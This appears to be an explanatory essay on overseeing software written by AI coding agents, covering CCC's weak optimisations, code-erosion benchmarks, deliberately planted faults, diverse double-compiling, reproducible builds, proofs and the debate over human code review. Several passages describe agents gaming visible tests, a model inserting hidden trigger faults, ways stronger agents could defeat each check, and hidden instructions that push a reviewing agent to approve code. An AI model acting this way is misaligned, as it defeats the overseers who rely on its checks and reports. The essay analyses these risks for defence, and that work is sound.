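An agent could pass a test of soundness alone by always answering "????", or a test of precision alone by always answering "0000". Codex had tools that checked both, and it produced better results than Regehr had seen in any real compiler or in his own group's earlier work. He hadn't limited the size of the code, and some of it was large.

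A similar pair for CCC would have checked both that it compiled valid programs correctly and that it rejected invalid ones.

### Optimisations that barely optimise

CCC also has elaborate optimisation passes that look plausible, but Regehr found that they seem to make very little difference to its output. For example, Shape of Code reports that CCC contains code for an optimisation that calculates a repeated expression only once, but in a few tests the compiled programs still calculated it every time.

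Carlini had assigned one agent to make the compiled code efficient. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, compared CCC with GCC on eight standard benchmark programs. When compiled with CCC, the programs ran on average at less than 30% of their GCC speed, and some executed more than ten times as many instructions. Regehr suggests that the agents should have been given a count of executed instructions to reduce, with unoptimised GCC as the baseline, but he admits he is only guessing that this would have worked.

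harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports a more extreme result from building the database SQLite with both compilers. Both versions answered every query correctly. With GCC's optimisations off, its version finished the benchmark in 10 seconds, while CCC's took over two hours, about 98% of it on one query. The article attributes this to the query needing about a billion steps, each of them slow in CCC's version. But GCC's version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, which is far too fast for a billion steps. CCC's version was probably searching in a different and much slower way, perhaps because of a miscompilation that affected only speed, which comparing the answers would not reveal.

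### Code that gets worse as agents extend it

Most tests check a program at one moment, but agents often extend the same code for weeks. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how code quality changes as agents extend a program. It has 36 problems, each of which reveals its requirements in three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. The tool later has to support JavaScript and C++, then more complex searches, and finally three more languages. An agent that assumed the code would always be Python has to rewrite a lot of the tool.

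At each stage, the agent starts a new session with only the new requirements and its own earlier code. It never sees the tests. The researchers also measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity is in functions that are already complicated. Each function f has a weight of

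C(f) × √L(f)

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions where C is above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 weighs 200. Ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 weigh 20 each, or 200 together. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

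Orlanski and colleagues compared the work of 15 models with 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents' code | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one case, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Instructions to avoid common kinds of bad code made the programs cleaner at the start, but their quality then declined about as fast as it did without the instructions. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) calls such decline a recurring finding about code written by language models.

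No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the stages. The standard is strict because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail.

Newer models do better. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* reports a September 2026 trial on six of the problems, in which Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 of 30 stages, though every model still accumulated defects. Horthy, who ran the trial, accepts that it was too small to be conclusive, and he has an interest in the result because he sells tools for supervising coding agents. His company let agents work with little supervision for three or four months, then abandoned the 30,000 to 40,000 lines they had produced.

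### Does messy code matter if nobody reads it?

Agents still have to change code that no human reads, and their changes can break working features, as often happened with CCC. It is unclear whether poor structure causes these failures.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents did on the same task when they started from two versions of a program, one with a part written by a person and the other with the same part written by an agent. Both versions passed the existing tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from the version with agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity generally didn't explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better.

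*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real sequences of three changes to 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers'. The gap grew to 14 points if the earlier tests also had to pass. In 68% of cases, the agents' earlier changes had left some of those tests failing, and agents almost never fixed these failures. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well as they did from the developers' code.

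The two studies reach different conclusions about whether agent code that passes its tests is still harder to build on. Pan and colleagues' projects were mostly small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the agents built on at most two of their own earlier changes, so structural problems may not have had time to appear. Both studies suggest that hidden mistakes in behaviour do more harm than complexity. Pan and colleagues' agents never saw the failing tests. An overseer could show them each failure, but would then have to replace the held-out test that revealed it.

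Regehr doubts that measures of code structure would be useful feedback for agents. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested such feedback. After each change, a tool gave the agent a list of the functions it had just edited that had a complexity above 6. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna's erosion was about 70% with a general reminder and almost zero with this feedback. But across four models, the feedback had no detectable effect on how many held-out tests the programs passed.

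An agent can lower erosion just by cutting a long function into pieces. In the example above, splitting the 100-line function into four with a complexity of about 6 each would reduce erosion from 50% to zero, even though the program would still contain the same branches. When Chapados and colleagues merged such pieces back together, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. Some of the simplification was real, since those models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches. The researchers expect simpler code to help in larger projects, but nobody has shown this yet.

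### Faults placed on purpose

The faults discussed so far have been mistakes. Someone with access to the agents, or in principle a model with its own aims, could also insert a fault deliberately. Such a fault might have no effect until the program receives one particular value.

A 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. If only one of them triggers the fault, n random tests have a chance of about n / 2⁶⁴ of including it:

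| Number of random values tested | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 200,000, as in Regehr's overnight run | 1 in 92 trillion |
| 100 billion, as in Bun's fuzzing by July | 1 in 184 million |
| A billion a second for a year | 1 in 585 |

At a billion tests a second, testing would take about 400 years to have an even chance of finding the value. Differential and metamorphic testing have the same problem because they also check only the inputs a tester tries.

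### When the source code is not enough

Reading the source code might reveal such a fault. But Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, argued in his 1984 Turing Award lecture that even the full source code can't establish that a compiler is trustworthy. A computer runs the compiler's executable, the file of processor instructions, which may contain something the source code doesn't. Most compilers compile their own source code, so a corrupted executable could corrupt each new version. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

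Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a defence that uses a second compiler. He credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who took inspiration from an exercise that McKeeman and colleagues had devised for finding compiler bugs. Suppose A is the executable under suspicion, s is its supposed source code, and T is a different compiler:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, find out why before going on.
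2. Compile s with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will contain different instructions from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if s is A's source code, A and B are translations of the same program, so they should behave the same way and compile the same source code into identical files. In step 1, A produced a copy of itself, so C should be identical to A. The tester never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so A can't influence C.

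The check depends on four assumptions:

- T, and the computer used for the check, contain nothing that would corrupt the result in the same way as A.
- T gives every feature used in s the meaning that s relies on.
- The settings and other inputs that affect the result are the same in steps 1 and 3.
- The compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

A mismatch may come from an ordinary bug in T, or from a compiler that writes the current time into its output, so it doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with A. A match is much more informative. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler corrupted for the test.

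T can be very slow, and it needs to compile only one program correctly. Wheeler suggests writing a new compiler for the purpose, which agents have made much cheaper. CCC's slow output would not rule it out as T when checking a compiler written in C, although its miscompilations might cause mismatches. But Wheeler recommends a T as unrelated to A as possible, and preferably much older. If the same model had written both compilers, an overseer worried about that model would have little reason to accept the first assumption.

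A match proves only that the executable corresponds to its source code, and any fault in the source will be in both. Wheeler answers that people can then examine the source in the usual ways, but with agent-written software nobody may have done so. The method therefore rules out faults that exist only in the executable, but leaves the larger problem of unread source code.

### Reproducible builds

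For other software, the equivalent check is a reproducible build. *Lila* (2026) defines this as one in which the same source code, built with the same tools, gives an identical executable on any machine at any time. Anyone can then rebuild a program and confirm that the published file matches its source. The agents don't have to write the same code twice, since the build starts from their existing code.

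In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software now blocks new packages from the next release if nobody can reproduce them, though a follow-up message (2026) allows for exceptions. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing until independent parties rebuild programs and compare the results, and that very few do.

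If everyone rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler, the results will all match. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) therefore recommends combining reproducible builds with bootstrappable ones, which build up the compiler itself from a very small starting program. It also recommends regular source code audits.

### What a proof can exclude

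A proof covers every input, including the one value in 2⁶⁴ that random tests would miss. If its trusted base is sound, what it can exclude depends on what the theorem covers:

| Possible fault | Can a proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong result for one rare input | Yes, if the theorem defines the right result for every input |
| One customer opening another's files | Yes, if the theorem covers every way of reaching them |
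| Something in the executable that is not in the source code | Yes, if the proof is about the executable, as it was for xv6 |
| Secret data leaking through the time a calculation takes | Only if the theorem and the model of the processor include timing |
| A design that makes the next change difficult | No, because this depends on changes nobody has specified yet |
| A specification that asks for the wrong thing | No |

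A theorem about a program's results also doesn't cover what else the program does, such as sending a copy of the data somewhere. An overseer worried about deliberate faults therefore has to decide what the program must never do, and shouldn't leave that choice to the agents that wrote it.

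## Does this amount to scalable oversight, and what must people still inspect?

Testing and proof depend on many tasks that take people's time, such as deciding what a program must never do, finding a reference program, writing a generator or reading a theorem. A method provides scalable oversight only if this human effort grows more slowly than the software and the method's verdicts stay reliable as the coding agents get stronger.

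Reading the code takes too much effort, because a program ten times as long takes ten times as long to read. A fixed set of visible tests needs no extra effort as the code grows, but a capable agent can find ways to pass it without meeting the specification. Most of the other methods do better:

| Method | What people must supply | What makes this work grow | How a stronger agent might defeat it |
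|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Correct answers that the agents never see | Features and their combinations | Find or guess the tests |
| Differential testing | A reference program, and a ruling on disputed results | Features that the reference lacks | Hide the reference inside its own program |
| Random program generation | A generator and an oracle | The input language | Tailor the program to the generator |
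| Metamorphic testing | Relations that must hold | Features | Satisfy the relations with a wrong program |
| Translation validation | Definitions of both languages, and which inputs are valid | New languages and new functions | Exploit a fault in the checker |
| Machine-checked proof | A theorem and its definitions | The behaviour that the theorem covers | Exploit a weak theorem or a fault in the checker |

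Compilers come closest to meeting both conditions. Csmith was hard to write, but it can test any C compiler, and CCC could double in size without anyone having to change Csmith.

A product with many separate features is harder to oversee because each feature needs its own tests, relations or theorems. Suppose each requirement takes ten lines to state precisely, and the agents write 500 lines of code to meet it. With 200 requirements, people read 2,000 lines instead of 100,000, which at 200 lines an hour takes 10 hours instead of 500. If the product grows tenfold by adding requirements, reading them still takes a fiftieth as long as reading the code, but that time also grows tenfold, to 100 hours. It would grow more slowly than the software only if some of the new code met existing requirements better, for example by making the program faster.

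Proof and translation validation hold up best as agents get stronger, because no agent can find a valid proof of a false theorem. Stronger agents can also prove more theorems without making each one harder to read. But a proof of a weak theorem guarantees little, no matter how capable the agent that wrote it.

### The case for ending code review

Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop reviewing most changes now, because agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply. Agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of what has changed. An agent can consider a whole file, its history and its tests together, while a person usually reads only the lines that changed. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more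 than a day for a response.

Monperrus's best argument is against having agents write code and people approve it, as many companies now do. Code from a language model usually looks tidy, and checking it properly is tiring, so reviewers tend to approve whatever passes the tests. As agents write more, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention. The company loses much of the speed it gained from agents and gets little assurance. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and call on a person only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky.

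Studies of reviewers give this argument some support. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they left 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient overall. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the increase for agents' changes remained after allowing for the date and size of each change. But the agents may have improved during the study, which would make more approvals reasonable, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly.

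More reassuringly, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Both findings can be true if people now review more of the agents' changes but look at each one less closely. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only human reviewer was the developer who had given the agent the task, and it is debatable whether that counts as independent review.

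### What human reviewers find

Monperrus is right that reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than bugs. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, classified 570 review comments at Microsoft. Only 14% were about defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change.

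These percentages don't show what share of bugs reviewers find. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) measured that share with 29 developers and small programs containing planted problems. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the problems. The median was still 50% when they first received a ChatGPT review, which already listed an average of 42% of the problems, because they concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Current models would find more of the problems, but people may still focus on the code a model flags. An overseer who wants an independent human review should therefore get it before showing the reviewer an agent's findings.

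More recent evidence suggests that people and agents miss different bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* used 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged, and the other half were found later. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone, so ending human review would have let through about ten more bugs per hundred. The researchers chose the even split, so the totals would differ in projects with more or less careful reviewers.

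The leading agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. This is especially concerning when an agent wrote the code, since it usually writes the comments and the description too. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

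People were much better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of agents' suggested code changes, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. The agents' suggestions that developers did adopt added more complexity than people's did. So agents don't yet seem to serve every purpose of review as well as people do.

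People and agents both miss defects when they review code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that had escaped review in Google's Chromium OS. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, reports Anthropic's estimate that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Human reviewers can do better when they know what to look for. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes research in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability, but many found it once they knew the change contained one. An overseer with a few hours of expert time might therefore get more from a search for one dangerous kind of fault, such as a missing access check, than from a general review.

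### Ownership and responsibility

Practitioners also give reasons for keeping human review that have little to do with bugs. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions. Many writers said reviewers learn how the code works, junior developers learn from senior colleagues' comments, and a careful reviewer takes some responsibility for the result. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." If reviews become superficial, people may also lose the knowledge they need to review the next change. The study organises these opinions into a theory but does not test them.

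Monperrus replies that agents can explain a change whenever someone asks, and that mentoring and pair programming can replace the conversations that review used to prompt. Teams can examine a program's architecture in design documents, and its ethical consequences when they set requirements and monitor the released product. He suggests having several agents review each change and requiring them to agree, to reduce missed bugs. His own experiment with Ron and Baudry is a reason for caution, because programs by different agents failed together almost four times as often as they would have if they failed independently.

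He would still require a person's approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which someone must be legally accountable. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, also thinks a person must own the decision to release each change, but need not read every line of it. The dispute is therefore mostly about which changes are risky enough for a person to examine. An overseer who receives 100,000 lines in two weeks can't read them all and needs something shorter to inspect.

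### A contract written before the code

Sion and April propose a Verification Contract, which states what must be demonstrated before the software is released. For each requirement, it lists claims that a test could disprove, called guarantees, and the evidence needed to support them. An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before the builder starts, so the builder can't adjust the claims to suit its program.

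An entry for the ticket-payment service described earlier might say:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Retrying a payment never charges the customer twice |
| Guarantee 1 | Requests with the same key lead to at most one charge, even if they arrive together |
| Guarantee 2 | After a crash and a successful retry, there is exactly one charge and one matching record |
| Evidence for guarantee 1 | Tests of every order in which the steps of two requests can occur |
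| Evidence for guarantee 2 | 100,000 random series of purchases, with crashes and lost replies, and no failures |
| Check on the tests | They detect two planted faults: recording the key before charging the card, and not sending the key to the payment company |
| Open question | Does a new key always mean that the customer wants another ticket? |

A ticket seller could answer the open question without knowing how to program, and the team could then change the specification before the agents write any code.

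After testing, an assurance report gives the status of each requirement, the evidence behind it, and anything that nobody has checked. It might mark guarantee 1 as verified and guarantee 2 as violated, with a short series of requests that anyone can rerun to see the failure. It might also list running two copies of the service in different data centres as untested. The builder receives the failing requests but not the tests. Sion and April leave out an overall score because nobody has a sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. A person then decides whether to release the software.

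The contract is based on assurance cases, which safety engineers use to justify relying on a system. An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them, sometimes as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Writing out the argument can expose a hidden assumption. For example, the payment tests use a copy of the payment company's service, so they support the guarantees only if the real service handles a repeated key in the same way, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

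The amount of evidence should depend on the risk. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires more checks, and more independent ones, where a failure would be more serious. Sion and April suggest that a contract could require tests to detect every fault planted in the code that controls access to documents, but accept ordinary example tests for a formatting tool.

They argue that a contract grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code. This makes it much shorter than the program, but a large product usually has more requirements than a small one. Their experiment with 46 planted faults tested the checking agents and produced no contracts or reports. Nobody has yet shown that an assurance report helps people make better release decisions.

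Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, goes further and proposes that people read only specifications written in logic. In Hickey's illustrative example, a reviewer reads 15 lines of specification instead of 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof. Hickey estimates that this approach would cut human review by more than 90%, but has not yet measured the reduction or tested how well engineers understand such specifications. The xv6 theorem is a less encouraging example, because the definitions behind it were almost four times as long as the kernel.

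### A healthcare platform run by a non-programmer

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform helps staff take notes, schedule appointments and run payroll. She couldn't have written the code or reviewed it thoroughly. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

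She approved the plan for each feature before an agent wrote the code, and a separate agent then reviewed the code in a fresh session. She tried the result herself on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her approval. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from the live data. Agents could suggest lessons for later sessions, but she decided which to keep.

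This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. It worked less well for things she had to learn about from other software:

- Several backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks had returned a result and all 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%.
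- A monitor mistook a long-running task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had agents recreate a known failure and confirmed that the test detected it. Sion and April drew a similar lesson when their own software ran some tests incorrectly. They recommend that such software reject a test it can't run, instead of recording it as a failure.

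Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four lists of security concerns that nobody had consulted when writing the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items. That is impressive for someone without training, but covering an item doesn't show that the platform is secure against it. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that her methods reduced the number of faults.

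### When agents write the checks too

Agents can write the specifications, generators and relations as well as the program. Someone then has to check those, and if another agent does it, someone has to check that agent's work too. An overseer can end the chain with something a person can judge directly, or with an experiment whose result doesn't depend on an agent's opinion.

People can judge small pieces of software, such as a proof kernel or a short, slow reference program. They can also judge concrete examples. Hickey suggests having a separate agent turn the original request into sample inputs and outputs, then prove that the formal specification requires those outputs. A person who can't read logic can still say whether a customer who pressed "Pay" twice for one £40 ticket should pay £80.

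An overseer can test the agents' checks by secretly planting faults in the software. If the checks detect all of 59 planted faults, the overseer can be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for clean test runs, that they miss fewer than 5% of faults like these. The number of faults needed is the same for a program of 10,000 lines or ten million, so this part of oversight does scale. But the planted faults have to resemble the ones that matter, and a person should choose at least some of them, because an agent might overlook the same kinds of fault when planting them as when testing for them.

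The same idea can expose a weak theorem. Hickey proposes planting bugs in a program that agents have proved correct. If a bug matters but agents can still prove the theorem, the theorem is too weak. He would also require an example in which all the theorem's assumptions are true. Such an example wouldn't have exposed the worthless theorem about crashes in the xv6 project, because the theorem assumed that the computer restarts with a fresh copy of its disk, which can happen. Planting a bug in the code that recovers files after a crash probably would have exposed it, because the agents could still have proved the theorem. An agent would have to try to repair the proof after each planted bug, since even a harmless change can break a proof.

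### Releasing in stages

Real use provides evidence that doesn't depend on any agent's idea of how people will behave. An overseer can release a new version to a few users, watch for failures, and return to the old version if any occur.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would cause about ten failures on the first day, instead of 1,000 in a full release. If the first 10,000 requests all succeed, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. As with test runs, this bound holds only if the first users resemble the rest and the monitors detect every failure. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would take ten days to appear, on average.

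Sion and April would use what happens after release to update the contract, adding a guarantee or an open question when an incident shows that an assumption was wrong. Osmani argues that how quickly a team can stop reading its code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure the checks missed. A small trial may be enough to guard against a misplaced button, which is easy to fix, but a leaked medical record can't be recalled, so the overseer needs strong evidence before the first patient uses the software. A staged release also gives little protection against a deliberate fault that stays inactive until everyone has the new version.

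Returning to an old version may also require restoring old data. The healthcare platform's monitors could report that a backup had run even if the backup was unusable. Restoring a backup on a spare computer before each major release and checking that all the records are there would be much better evidence that the overseer can undo a mistake.
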